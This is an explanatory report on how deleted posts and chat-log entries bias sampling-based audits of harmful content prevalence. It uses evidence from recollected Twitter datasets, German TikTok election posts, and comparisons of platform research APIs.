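# Do deleted outputs bias audits of AI systems? Evidence from social media APIs and retained chat logs

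## How deletion can bias an audit

An audit by sampling estimates how common something is in a collection too large to read in full. The auditor first defines the collection, such as every public post on a platform in one day or every answer a chatbot gave in a month. The auditor then draws a random sample of items, which may be posts, messages, images or answers, and has people or a classifier label each one as harmful or not. The harmful share of the sample is used to estimate the prevalence, which is the harmful share of all the items produced. What counts as harmful varies with the audit. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, for example, concerns the prevalence of misinformation on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. Other audits cover hate speech, scams or sexual images.

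Few auditors have a complete collection to sample from. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) came close in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They used a record of all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022. Another team had captured each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so the record lacks any that disappeared before then. They drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets and had three trained native speakers label each one. Averaged over eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's own policy, which scales to roughly 225,000 hateful original tweets a day in those languages.

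### What the auditor can draw from

Most auditors collect data much later, through a platform's public API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program requests data from another. An auditor sends a query, such as a keyword with a date range or a list of post identifiers, and the API returns the matching posts with some details about each. It can return only what the platform still makes available. Twitter's academic API let researchers search back without any time limit, but, as Elmas (2023) points out in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, they could not retrieve tweets that were no longer on the platform.

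Dedicated research tools have had the same gap. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examines posts that disappeared from Facebook around the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. CrowdTangle, then Facebook's main transparency tool, dropped posts some time after they disappeared from Facebook. The study was possible only because another team had happened to be recording new posts every day. Delays in adding new content can also cause losses. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), new videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in TikTok's research API, so a video that lasts only a day may never enter it.

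Evaluations of AI systems in everyday use often start instead from a stored chat log, the company's record of users' prompts, the system's answers, and usually the time and account. Users see part of this log as their chat history. Outsiders normally have no public API for such logs, so the auditor is either the company itself or someone who obtained a copy from the company, from users or through a court.

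With either source, the auditor samples from the retained pool, meaning the items still available, and an item can fail to reach that pool in several ways:

- In author withdrawal, the person who made the item deletes it or makes it private.
- In platform removal, the company that hosts the item takes it down or suspends the account behind it.
- In regeneration, a user asks an AI system for another answer to the same prompt, and the new answer may replace or hide the earlier one.
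- Some items the company never stores, or stores only briefly, as with a temporary chat that stays out of the user's history or a business customer's "zero data retention" arrangement.

These causes are often hard to tell apart from outside the platform. Goldstein and colleagues could see that a post was no longer public but not whether its author or Facebook had taken it down. *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a dataset of political TikTok posts from Germany, therefore uses "deletion" for any post that could no longer be retrieved, whoever was responsible, and only then tries to separate the causes. Knowing the cause helps to explain or predict a bias, but to calculate it an auditor needs only the retention rate, the share of items of a given kind still available at the time of sampling. Elmas calls this rate "turnout".

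### Counts and prevalence

Deletion can produce two errors that are easy to confuse. If an auditor reports the number of harmful items, any deletion of harmful items makes that number too low, whether or not harmless items were also deleted. If the auditor reports prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, deletion of harmless items matters just as much, because they make up most of the denominator.

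The size of the prevalence error follows from a short calculation. Suppose users produce N items, of which a share p is harmful. When the auditor arrives, a share h of the harmful items survives, and a share r of all items. The retained pool then holds p × h × N harmful items out of r × N items in total. N cancels, and the prevalence in the retained pool, q, is

q = p × h / r

An auditor who samples flawlessly from the retained pool will estimate q and may well report it as p. The estimate is too low when h is smaller than r, correct when they are equal, and too high when h is larger. The overall rate r is itself an average of the rate for harmful items and the rate for the rest. Writing s for the retention rate of the rest,

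r = p × h + (1 − p) × s

Since r always lies between h and s, comparing h with r comes to the same thing as comparing harmful items with harmless ones.

Suppose an audit covers 100,000 items, of which 2,000 (2%) are harmful. If half of the harmful items and 80% of the others survive deletion, 1,000 harmful items and 78,400 others remain. The share of all items that survive, r, is then 79.4%, and the auditor finds a prevalence of about 1.26%. If instead 80% of the harmful items and half of the others survive, 1,600 of the 50,600 remaining items are harmful, and the auditor finds a prevalence of about 3.16%.

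| Harmful items retained | Other items retained | Harmful items left | All items left | Prevalence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1,000 | 79,400 | 1.26% |
| 80% | 50% | 1,600 | 50,600 | 3.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.00% |

In every row, the true figures are 2,000 harmful items and a prevalence of 2%. The count of surviving harmful items is always too low, but the estimated prevalence is too low in the first row, too high in the second and correct in the third. In the third row, deletion is unrelated to harm, so the estimate is correct even though half the items are gone. If 90% of harmful and harmless items alike had been deleted, the estimate would still be correct apart from the extra noise of a smaller pool. An auditor can therefore infer very little about the bias in estimated prevalence from the amount of deletion alone.

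An overestimate of prevalence can also be much larger than an underestimate. If the true prevalence is 2%, an estimate can be at most two percentage points too low. But if a company kept every harmful item and one in ten of the others, the retained items would show a prevalence of about 17%. Some auditors estimate the number of harmful items by multiplying the prevalence they found by the known number of items produced, so that number can be too high as well.

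When Tonneau and colleagues queried their Twitter data again five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, either because accounts had been suspended or because the author or platform had deleted single tweets. Someone counting hateful tweets then would have found about 179,000 for the day instead of 225,000. But tweets that were not hateful had also disappeared. After some statistical controls, the gap between the two groups was only about 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +5.6, so it may have been zero. If the gap was 2.6 points, h is 79.6% and r is about 82%, and a true prevalence of 0.29% would have shrunk only to about 0.28%.

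By contrast, 56.5% of scams from the same platform and months had disappeared. Assuming the same retention rate for everything else, a late audit would have found little more than half of the true prevalence of scams. Whether a platform's data are biased therefore depends on which harm the auditor is counting.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Labeling more items reduces random sampling error but does not correct the bias from deletion. In the first row of the table, a random sample of 1,000 surviving items would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.95%, which only just excludes the true value of 2%. If the pool were large enough to supply a sample of 100,000, the interval would narrow to about 1.2% to 1.3%, making the auditor far more confident in a wrong estimate.

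Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official figures for the share of US adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated that share by 17 percentage points. In April, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was about 4 points off in May, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

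To explain the gap they split the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of cases recorded, and the standard deviation σ measures how much the cases differ. The correlation ρ measures how closely a case's value is related to whether it is recorded. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows. When the people who respond differ from those who do not, ρ settles at some other value, and collecting more responses in the same way does not change it.

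The same identity applies to deletion if we treat the retained pool as the sample. In the first row of the table, ρ is about −0.10, the middle factor is 0.51 and σ is 0.14. Their product, −0.74 percentage points, is the drop from 2% to 1.26%. An auditor who read all 79,400 surviving items would, on average, estimate the rate no more accurately than one who read about 360 items drawn at random from the original 100,000.

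Even a very small correlation can make an election poll much less accurate. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) applied the method to unweighted responses from a 60,000-person survey taken around the 2024 US presidential election. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each predicted Donald Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 people would. The average correlation was only −0.0044, but each sample covered just a few hundredths of a percent of the state's voters, which made the middle factor large, between 40 and 70. That factor is usually smaller in an audit of retained items, because much of the original collection remains. But the correlation can be larger when people or companies delete items because of their content.

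### Missing not at random

Statisticians describe missing data with terms that go back to a classification Donald Rubin published in 1976. Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of going missing. Stef van Buuren's example, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, is a weighing scale whose batteries run out. The same would be true of an audit if a server fault wiped a random tenth of a log. The auditor's estimates would be less precise but not biased.

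Data are "missing at random" when the chance of going missing differs between groups the auditor can identify but is the same for every case within a group. In van Buuren's example, a weighing scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone has recorded the surface. In an audit of tweets, the groups could be languages. In the data of Tonneau and colleagues, 20.8% of replies in Turkish had disappeared after five months, compared with 7.2% of those in Spanish, and hate was also more common in Turkish (0.50% of tweets against 0.32%). A late sample that pooled the two languages would contain too few Turkish tweets and therefore slightly too little hate, even if hateful tweets survived as well as others within each language. An auditor who knows how many tweets each language began with can weight the groups back to their original sizes.

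The hard case is data missing not at random, where the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself or on something else the auditor cannot see. *Types of missing data*, by Bland, gives the example of a person who skips a drug test because they took drugs the night before. Selective deletion, where harmful items are retained at a different rate from other items, is of this type whenever the items' recorded details cannot account for the difference. Moderators cause it directly when they remove posts for being abusive, as do users when they delete conversations because they are uneasy about what the chatbot wrote.

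An auditor cannot tell from the surviving data alone whether deletion was even or selective. A prevalence of 1.26% in the retained pool is consistent with a true figure of 1.26% and even deletion, or a true figure of 2% and selective deletion. Bland makes the general point about a clinical trial with missing depression scores, where nobody could tell from the data whether the scores were missing at random. To find out, an auditor needs information from outside the pool, such as an earlier copy of the same items. Without it, the auditor can only give a range of possible answers.

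In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020), a study of social media users, 82% of participants had deleted some of their posts, and 51% felt that a deleted post is sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its owner. These findings give reason to doubt that people delete at random, but they don't establish the direction of the bias, because an embarrassing post can be harmless and many abusive posts don't embarrass their authors.

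The guess is even weaker for chat logs. The person who deletes a conversation usually did not produce the answer being audited. Nobody else was going to read the conversation, so one common reason for deleting a public post does not apply. A company could delete harmful answers sooner than others or keep them longer as evidence of misuse, and these two policies would shift the estimate in opposite directions. Each kind of AI log therefore requires evidence on whether h is lower than, equal to, or higher than r.

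## Twitter datasets collected again after deletions

Researchers who study Twitter often have the earlier copy they need to test for selective deletion. For years the company streamed tweets to researchers live, and those who saved the stream still had the tweets that were later deleted. Twitter's rules mostly barred researchers from sharing the text of large collections, so they published lists of tweet identifiers, and anyone repeating a study had to fetch the tweets again. Researchers can compare the second collection with the original to see which tweets are missing and whether abusive ones disappeared more often.

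### How much disappears

Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, compared the original and recollected versions of 30 datasets, which together held 147 million tweets. The datasets covered events between 2012 and 2016, including the Super Bowl, Hurricane Sandy and the Paris attacks. In May 2016, 81.4% of the tweets were still available, though for some events the figure was below 70%.

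Elmas found heavier losses a few years later. The Internet Archive holds a 1% random sample of all tweets from 2011 to 2021, saved from Twitter's live stream. Elmas took 10,000 tweets from this sample for nearly every day of 2020 as a control set, about 3.5 million in all, and tried to fetch them again in October 2021. Only 61% could be retrieved, though all were less than two years old.

Elmas also built sets of tweets on particular topics by searching the archive for keywords, copying how published studies had collected theirs. The retention rate was highest, at about 70%, for tweets about the iPhone from the weeks around a product launch in 2020. It was lowest, at 15%, for tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory linked to the riot at the US Capitol. Twitter had announced in January 2021 that it had suspended 70,000 accounts for promoting QAnon. Age mattered too, as every set from 2016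 had lost more than half its tweets. Yet tweets from 2020 about two controversial subjects, Donald Trump and George Floyd, survived better than the control set.

Political scientists have published lists of tweet identifiers alongside their papers. Küpfer (2024) used 16 of these lists in *Non-random Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* to check how many of the tweets were still available in May 2023. For the ten lists from studies of ordinary political content, 78% of tweets remained on average. For the six from studies of what Küpfer calls sensitive content (disinformation, hate speech, violence, terrorism or bots), only 36% remained. The average publication year was 2020 in both groups, so age probably does not explain the gap, though six datasets are too few for a precise figure.

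These are retention rates for whole topics. To estimate the bias in prevalence, an auditor has to compare abusive and harmless tweets within each topic.

### The abusive share of what survives

Elmas made that comparison with automated measures. Perspective, a tool from Jigsaw and Google, scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Elmas counted a tweet as hate speech if its highest score exceeded 0.61. A second tool, VADER, rated how negative the wording was.

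The hate speech measure is much broader than Twitter's own definition, since an insult or a swear word can be enough. This is one reason it flagged 17.5% of the tweets in one set, while annotators applying Twitter's policy for Tonneau and colleagues found hate in 0.29%. Harmless tweets that it flags by mistake probably survive about as often as other harmless tweets, which pulls the retention rate of "hateful" tweets toward the average. The real gap may therefore be larger than the one Elmas measured.

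In almost every set, the share of hateful tweets fell when the tweets were collected again, usually slightly. The largest fall was 4.3 percentage points, from 17.5% to 13.2%. By the formula in the previous section, hateful tweets in that set survived about three quarters as often as tweets in general. The share of negative tweets fell by at most 2.6 points, from 17.3% to 14.7%, in a 2016 set about Hillary Clinton. On most controversial topics, hateful tweets survived at close to the overall rate.

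The gap was wider for some topics that few people argue about, including the iPhone, *Star Wars* and the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. In the iPhone set, 69% of all tweets survived but only 56% of the hateful ones. If 10% of the original tweets had been hateful, an auditor working from the recollected set would find

10% × 0.56 / 0.69 ≈ 8.1%

The auditor would miss 44% of the hateful tweets but would underestimate their prevalence by only about a fifth, because many harmless tweets were missing too. Elmas suggests that Twitter's routine moderation may explain the gap on such topics.

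In the QAnon dataset, the share of hateful tweets rose instead, by 5.4 points after recollection, and the share of negative tweets rose by 6.6 points. Suppose that 2,000 of every 10,000 original QAnon tweets were hateful. With 15% retained, 1,500 tweets remain, and if 25.4% of those are hateful, 381 hateful tweets are left. An auditor who counted hateful tweets would miss 81% of them, while one who estimated prevalence would report 25.4% instead of 20%. The 20% is an assumption, but the undercount would be similar with a starting share of 10% (77%) or 30% (82%).

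Elmas tentatively suggests that Twitter removed the people promoting QAnon, who may have written about it positively, and left the people who attacked it. The vocabulary in the conspiracy theory sets fits this explanation, since hashtags used by believers, such as #GreatAwakening, were typical of the missing tweets, while the phrase "conspiracy theory" was typical of those that remained. An audit of the remaining tweets would therefore have overestimated how common hostile language about QAnon was, and would probably have greatly underestimated how common QAnon promotion was.

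Elmas also tested 2.6 million tweets about immigration to the United States, which another team had collected live in 2018 and 2019 and classified by how they portrayed immigrants. When Elmas fetched the tweets again, 56.9% were left. Of those that portrayed immigrants as a threat, 45.6% had survived, compared with about 65% of those that portrayed them as heroes or victims. A sample collected late would therefore show the threat category at about 80% of its true share. Threat was still the most common of the three categories, so a researcher using the late sample would have ranked them correctly but underestimated the most hostile one. Selective deletion can therefore affect hostile opinion as well as insults, since many of these tweets would not count as abuse under any platform's rules.

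Deletion also changed whose tweets remained. Elmas estimated users' political leaning from the accounts they followed, with positive scores for Republican leaning and negative scores for Democratic. In the control set, the average score fell from 0.15 to −0.23 after deletions. The method could score only 15% of the tweets, but almost all of the topic sets shifted in the same direction. An auditor who used data collected after deletions to compare abuse between political camps would therefore have too few tweets from Republican-leaning users.

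Zubiaga's results look more reassuring. For each group of years, Zubiaga compared how often each word appeared in the original and recollected tweets and found no statistically significant difference. Hashtags and languages also stayed representative, but most details about the tweets and their authors, such as retweet and follower counts, did not. The text stayed representative partly because when a tweet disappears, others with the same words often remain.

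But comparing whole vocabularies can easily miss a change in something rare. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful and deletion halves that share, only about one tweet in 700 is affected. Overall word frequencies would barely change, but an audit of hate speech would underestimate its prevalence by half. Elmas adds that events like the Super Bowl give people little reason to break Twitter's rules, and that moderation may have been lighter in the years Zubiaga studied. Küpfer raises a similar objection to general samples, and cites a study of Twitter's academic API by Pfeffer and colleagues as another that found no alarming pattern. Zubiaga's finding can be correct for the language of an event as a whole without applying to the abusive tweets about it.

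### Violent tweets from the 2020 election

Küpfer tested how such losses affect a published result. A 2023 article by Kim examined violent tweets around the 2020 US presidential election and the groups they targeted. Kim published the identifiers of 215,923 tweets from September 2020 to early January 2021 that a classifier had labeled violent. In November 2022, Küpfer was able to retrieve 35,552 of them (16.5%).

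Küpfer then tried to reproduce Kim's central findings from the surviving tweets and got significantly different results. Küpfer also compared the surviving tweets with word counts Kim had published for a random sample of 5,000 violent tweets, and found that they no longer represented the original data on several essential points. A researcher who began the same study two years late would not have had those counts and could not have noticed the problem.

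This is strong evidence that a late sample can misrepresent the violent tweets themselves, but estimating the error in their prevalence also requires the retention rate of the other election tweets. The full list of more than 300 million tweets that Kim started from is not public, but Elmas's control set offers a rough substitute. If 61% of all election tweets had survived, as in that set, a late audit would have measured the prevalence of violent tweets at about 27% of its true value. The 61% rate is probably too high, because Küpfer collected the tweets again about a year later than Elmas did, and more would have disappeared by then. But even if only 40% of all election tweets had survived, the measured prevalence would have been 41% of the true value. For the bias to disappear, almost five in six of the other tweets would also have had to vanish, as happened with QAnon.

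### One day of tweets after five months

The study of hate speech enforcement by Tonneau and colleagues comes closer to a direct measurement, because it uses random samples and human annotators, so its comparison doesn't depend on keyword searches or classifiers. Some hateful tweets may have disappeared in the roughly ten minutes before the team collected its copy. To see whether Twitter was removing the most blatant ones at once, the team searched the full day's record for nine phrases that call for killing members of a protected group. Of the 90 tweets found, five were genuine calls for violence. This suggests that even simple keyword filtering was not catching everything, but five tweets cannot show how many others Twitter had already caught.

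By February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, 50.0% of those with adult content (sexually explicit or strongly suggestive material) had disappeared, compared with 56.5% of scams and 20.4% of hateful tweets. The small gap between hateful tweets and the rest suggests a rate of roughly 18% for neutral tweets, and the figures for replies lead to nearly the same number. Replies made up 57% of the sample and 13.3% of them had disappeared, while other tweets disappeared about ten percentage points more often, which gives an overall rate of 17.6%.

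An auditor who sampled only the tweets still available would therefore have measured the prevalence of adult content at about 61% of its true value, compared with 53% for scams and 97% for hate. The scam figure is the least certain because it is based on only 147 tweets and the annotators often disagreed about what was a scam.

Severity made no visible difference. Of the 60 tweets with violent hate, 12 (20%) had disappeared, almost exactly the rate for hateful tweets in general. With so few tweets, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Annotators' uncertainty doesn't seem to be hiding a stronger effect either, since tweets that all three annotators called hateful disappeared about as often as tweets that only one did.

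The share of tweets with adult content that had disappeared varied widely by language. Of the 1,269 such tweets, 545 were in Turkish, and 72% of the Turkish ones had disappeared, compared with 33% in the other seven languages together. In a separate sample of English tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, only 14.7% of adult tweets had disappeared, and after statistical controls they were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Hateful tweets in that sample disappeared more often than others, by 5.5 percentage points, but without the Indian tweets the gap fell to 1.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. An auditor studying the same platform on the same day could therefore find a serious bias for adult content in Turkish and almost none in English.

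Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, between the posting date and the check. The new management restored some suspended accounts, which could have made removal look rarer than it was. The team found 31 of these accounts among the tweet authors in its data. None had posted a tweet labeled hateful, and excluding them did not change the results. The team also argues that most enforcement would have happened in the first weeks after posting, under the old moderators. The removal rates describe that period and may not hold for X today.

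### Suspensions and users' own deletions

Whether abusive tweets disappear more often than others depends partly on who removes them and how. For datasets from 2019 onward, Elmas could find out from Twitter why a tweet was unavailable. Of the missing tweets, 54% came from suspended accounts, 34% had been deleted, and 10% belonged to users who had made their accounts private, a change they could later reverse. Suspensions accounted for a much smaller share of the missing tweets on some uncontroversial topics, such as Netflix (26%) and Kobe Bryant (15%).

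When Twitter suspends an account, it hides all of the account's tweets, including the harmless ones. A sample collected after someone is suspended for abuse therefore also lacks that person's tweets about football or the weather, so the loss of the abusive tweets has less effect on the estimated prevalence. Tonneau and colleagues found traces of this among users whose sampled tweet was neutral. Scams made up 23% of the other tweets posted that day by those users whom Twitter later suspended, compared with 0.2% for those it did not suspend. Some of the neutral tweets had disappeared because the users who posted them were spammers. This makes little difference to an audit of scams, but in an audit of hate it removes harmless tweets from the pool and raises the estimated prevalence.

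Suspensions also explain most of the difference between the harms. Account suspensions removed 78 of the 83 missing scams and 485 of the 635 missing tweets with adult content. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted hate, compared with 8.2% of those who had not. More than half of the missing hateful tweets had been deleted individually, and the data do not show whether the author or Twitter deleted them.

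Users' own deletions can hide abuse more thoroughly, because people who manipulate a platform have a reason to remove the evidence. Earlier work summarized by Elmas found that bots had faked at least 47% of local trending topics in Turkey. For 70% of the fake trends, every tweet that had pushed the topic onto the list was later deleted. At least five published studies had attributed a bot campaign to the public because the bots' tweets could not be collected.

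Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of behavior across the whole platform in *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions*. Twitter sold a data stream that notified companies of each deletion so they could erase their own copies. The team recorded this stream for 30 days in April and May 2021 and kept only accounts that deleted at least ten tweets in a day, which left almost 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts.

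Most of these accounts do not appear malicious. About two thirds reached the threshold on only one day of the 30, and half of those accounts removed tweets that were typically more than a year old, as people do when they clear out their history. Another 27,065 accounts deleted tweets every day, and the tweets they removed were much newer. Accounts that deleted more often tended to score higher on a bot-detection tool.

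A small group of 1,715 accounts used deletion to get around Twitter's limit of 2,400 tweets a day. An account can post up to the limit, delete those tweets and start again. Some of the accounts that broke the limit more than once posted over 26,000 tweets in a day. Networks of accounts also repeatedly liked and unliked tweets that were later deleted, which could mislead the algorithm that decides what users see. By September 2021, Twitter had suspended only 13 of the 1,715 accounts, though a few may have had permission to exceed the limit, as Amazon's customer service account did.

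These accounts matter to an audit mainly because they leave gaps in the data. Someone who samples a day's tweets a week later will miss most of those that were posted in bulk and then deleted. The stream contained no text, however, so the team could not tell whether the deleted tweets were abusive. A user who deletes an entire history removes harmless and abusive tweets alike.

Researchers without access to the stream have estimated deletions from the total number of tweets shown on an account's profile. If the total falls from 500 on Monday to 400 on Tuesday, the user must have deleted at least 100 tweets, but may have deleted 150 and posted 50. When Torres-Lugo and colleagues checked this method against the actual deletion notices, it gave an average of 94 deletions a day, while the true figure was 171.

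Even that comparison overstates how well the method works, because it covers only cases in which the total fell by at least ten. If a user posts as many tweets as they delete, the total does not change and the method detects no deletions. An account that posts and deletes thousands of tweets every day can therefore look inactive, even though this is the behavior researchers studying manipulation would most want to find.

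### How far deletion hides abuse on Twitter

Late counts of abusive tweets were too low in every comparison here. The claim that deletions also lower the measured prevalence of abuse is less reliable. The table lists the cases with enough data for an estimate, starting with the largest underestimate.

| Tweets | Harmful tweets retained | All tweets retained | Prevalence found, as a share of the true figure |
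|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, one day in 2022 (Tonneau and colleagues) | 43.5% | about 82% | 53% |
| Adult content, same day (Tonneau and colleagues) | 50.0% | about 82% | 61% |
| Immigrants as a threat, 2018–2019 (Elmas) | 45.6% | 56.9% | 80% |
| Hateful tweets about the iPhone, 2020 (Elmas) | 56% | 69% | 81% |
| Hateful tweets, one day in 2022 (Tonneau and colleagues) | 79.6% | about 82% | 97% |
| Hateful tweets about QAnon, 2020 (Elmas) | 19%, if the true share was 20% | 15% | 127% |

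The violent election tweets would probably rank near the top, since so few of them survived. Hate speech in general, which many audits study, shows a much weaker effect, if any.

The results probably vary because Twitter's reason for removing accounts matched the audited harm more closely in some cases than in others. Twitter suspended many accounts that posted scams, so an audit of scams misses much of the relevant content. It suspended people who posted hate at about the same rate as other users, and the prevalence of hate hardly changed. It suspended QAnon accounts for promoting a conspiracy theory, and hostile tweets from their critics became a larger share of the tweets that remained. An auditor therefore can't use the bias measured on one topic to correct an estimate for another, even when both audits count hateful tweets.

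## What the TikTok, Meta and Reddit data leave out

On Twitter, researchers could save posts within minutes and check later which ones had disappeared. TikTok and Meta offer outsiders no real-time stream of posts. Their research tools supply posts a day or more after publication, so an auditor's first copy lacks any that disappeared in the meantime.

### German election posts on TikTok

*PoliTok-DE* covers posts about two German elections, the Saxony state election of September 2024 and the federal election of February 2025. The researchers built it in four steps:

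1. Each day they sent TikTok's research API a list of keywords, such as the names of parties and politicians, and asked for matching posts from Germany.
2. The API returned identifiers and descriptions but no videos, so they downloaded the videos from TikTok's website the same day.
3. Months later, they visited every post again to see whether it was still there.
4. For Saxony, annotators then watched a sample of the deleted posts and labeled them.

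TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* for developers gives the API's delay as up to 48 hours, but the German researchers found a longer lag in their tests and waited four days before collecting each day's posts. Videos that disappeared before collection are normally missing from the dataset, so they aren't counted as deletions.

Within that time, TikTok removes most of the videos that break its rules. IT-Online reported that it removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads. ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* puts the share removed within 24 hours at 94.4%. An audit through the API can therefore estimate how much harmful material TikTok failed to catch in the first few days, but not how much its users posted.

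Many posts that survived those days disappeared later. In June 2026, 16 months after the federal election, 295,101 of the 743,588 posts about it were gone (39.7%). The researchers attributed 198,790 of these losses, about two thirds, to author withdrawal and the other 96,311 to platform removal. They also checked 102,953 of the Saxony posts at three different times, which shows how the losses built up:

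| Election and time since | Posts gone | Withdrawn by authors | Removed by TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony, 1 month | 6.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Saxony, 3 months | 17.4% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Saxony, 4.5 months | 20.5% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Federal, 16 months | 39.7% | 26.7% | 13.0% |

The researchers inferred whether users or TikTok had removed missing posts from the status codes that the website returns, some of which TikTok does not document. Codes for withdrawal by the user usually appear alone, while codes for removal by TikTok appear several at a time. The researchers counted accounts that no longer exist as user withdrawals, although TikTok may have banned some of them, so the users' share of removals is probably a little too high.

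### Why TikTok's own removal rate is so much lower

TikTok reported removing between 0.7% and 0.9% of published videos per quarter in the first three quarters of 2025. The 13.0% in *PoliTok-DE* is 14 to 19 times as high, but the two figures measure different things. TikTok's rate covers videos on all subjects worldwide, while the dataset covers German posts about a heated election. TikTok reports removals for each quarter, while those in the dataset built up over 16 months. The 13.0% also includes posts that were under review, blocked in some countries or restricted by age, which TikTok does not report as removals under its Community Guidelines. Leaving out posts restricted only by country or age lowers the rate to 11.6%.

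The timing of removals makes the gap harder to explain. About 94% of the removals TikTok reported in 2025 came within 24 hours of posting, before the researchers could have collected the videos. If TikTok removes 0.9% of uploads and only 6% of those removals come after the first day, late removals affect about 0.05% of uploads, which is the figure to compare with 13.0%.

Action against whole accounts may explain part of the difference. Of the missing posts marked as under review, 87% also carried a code that seems to concern the author's account. If TikTok hides everything an account has posted, many harmless videos disappear too, and its count of rule-breaking videos may not include them. So TikTok may be reporting its removals accurately, but the comparison still shows that a platform-wide rate is a poor guide to how much has disappeared on one topic.

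### Which election posts disappeared

The right-wing party AfD (Alternative for Germany) appeared in 42.6% of all federal election posts and 49.8% of the deleted ones. About 316,800 posts mentioned the party, and about 147,000 of those were deleted. The remaining 169,800 or so made up 37.9% of the 448,487 surviving posts. A researcher who first collected the posts in June 2026 would have underestimated the AfD's share by almost five percentage points.

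In Saxony the deletions were more selective, but the bias was smaller. Posts that mentioned the AfD were nearly twice as likely to disappear as other posts (23.4% versus 12.8%). Since only 18.7% of Saxony posts had disappeared by the last check, the share of posts mentioning the party fell only from 56.3% to 53.1%.

These figures don't directly measure harm. The researchers searched for the letters "afd" in a post's description, so news reports and posts with the hashtag #noafd also count as mentions.

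The annotations come closer to what an audit of harm would need. Of the deleted Saxony posts in the sample, 20.5% conveyed intolerance, which the researchers define as denying others equal status and refusing to accept different perspectives, cultures or ideas. It is tempting to conclude that late audits miss a lot of intolerance. But the annotators labeled only deleted posts, and the bias depends on how common intolerance was among the posts that survived:

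| Intolerant share of surviving posts (assumed) | True share of all posts | Error of a late audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | 2.9 points too low |
| 20.5% | 20.5% | none |
| 30% | 28.2% | 1.8 points too high |

The researchers chose deleted posts because they hoped to find more intolerance there, so they evidently expected something like the first row. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A test would need a random sample of surviving posts with the same dates and keywords, and the same annotators would have to label both sets without knowing which posts had disappeared. Even then, a real difference might be hard to see, because the annotators often disagreed about intolerance. Their agreement score was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is about 0.66.

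TikTok's API omits some videos that have not been deleted. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports an experiment in which the API returned no data for one in eight videos that users had donated for research, including some of TikTok's own official videos. The API also has an option that is meant to return a random sample of matching posts, which would be ideal for estimating prevalence. The German researchers repeated the same requests and used the overlap between the results to estimate that the option drew on only 200 to 560 posts a day, while an ordinary search for the same keywords found 6,000 to 20,000. TikTok doesn't explain how posts enter that smaller pool, so a sample from it could be biased even if no posts had been deleted.

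### What test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram

Bekavac and Mayer compared the posts a user would see with those available through the platforms' research tools. They set up one test account on TikTok and one on Instagram, which Meta owns. Software scrolled through each account's recommended posts, liked those related to an election and saved everything the platform sent. The TikTok account ran from January to February 2025, around the German federal election, and the Instagram account from July to November 2024, before the US presidential election. Together they collected more than 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for these posts in TikTok's research API and Meta's equivalent, the Meta Content Library.

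They sort the losses into three classes. "Scope narrowing" means the tool does not return a post at all. "Metadata stripping" means it returns the post without some of the details sent to users' browsers. "Operational restrictions" limit how much data researchers can download and what they may do with it.

| Class of loss | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Scope narrowing | About 25% of posts missing | About 50% of posts missing |
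| Metadata stripping | About 83% of details missing | About 58% of details missing |
| Operational restrictions | 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day | 1,000 requests and 500,000 records a week |

Deletion is only one cause of scope narrowing. Until November 2024, Meta gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the posts the Instagram test account saw came from smaller accounts. Meta then lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers, which would exclude 11.45% of those posts, and a year later to 100, which would exclude 2.47%. Meta first lowered the threshold before the researchers ran their searches, so it is unclear how much of the 50% loss the follower rule explains. The 50% figure is also probably out of date. TikTok has no follower rule but leaves out posts by users under 18, which made up 0.64% of its test account's feed.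 Meta's tool also leaves out Instagram Stories, and both tools leave out live videos. The test accounts did not record either format.

A rule that excludes small accounts can bias prevalence estimates in the same way as deletion, but the audit did not measure whether small accounts post harmful material more or less often than large ones.

Posts also disappeared from TikTok itself. By March 4, 2025, 23.3% of the posts shown to the test account were no longer online. Depending on the date of the check, between 32.5% and 42% of the missing posts had more than 100,000 plays.

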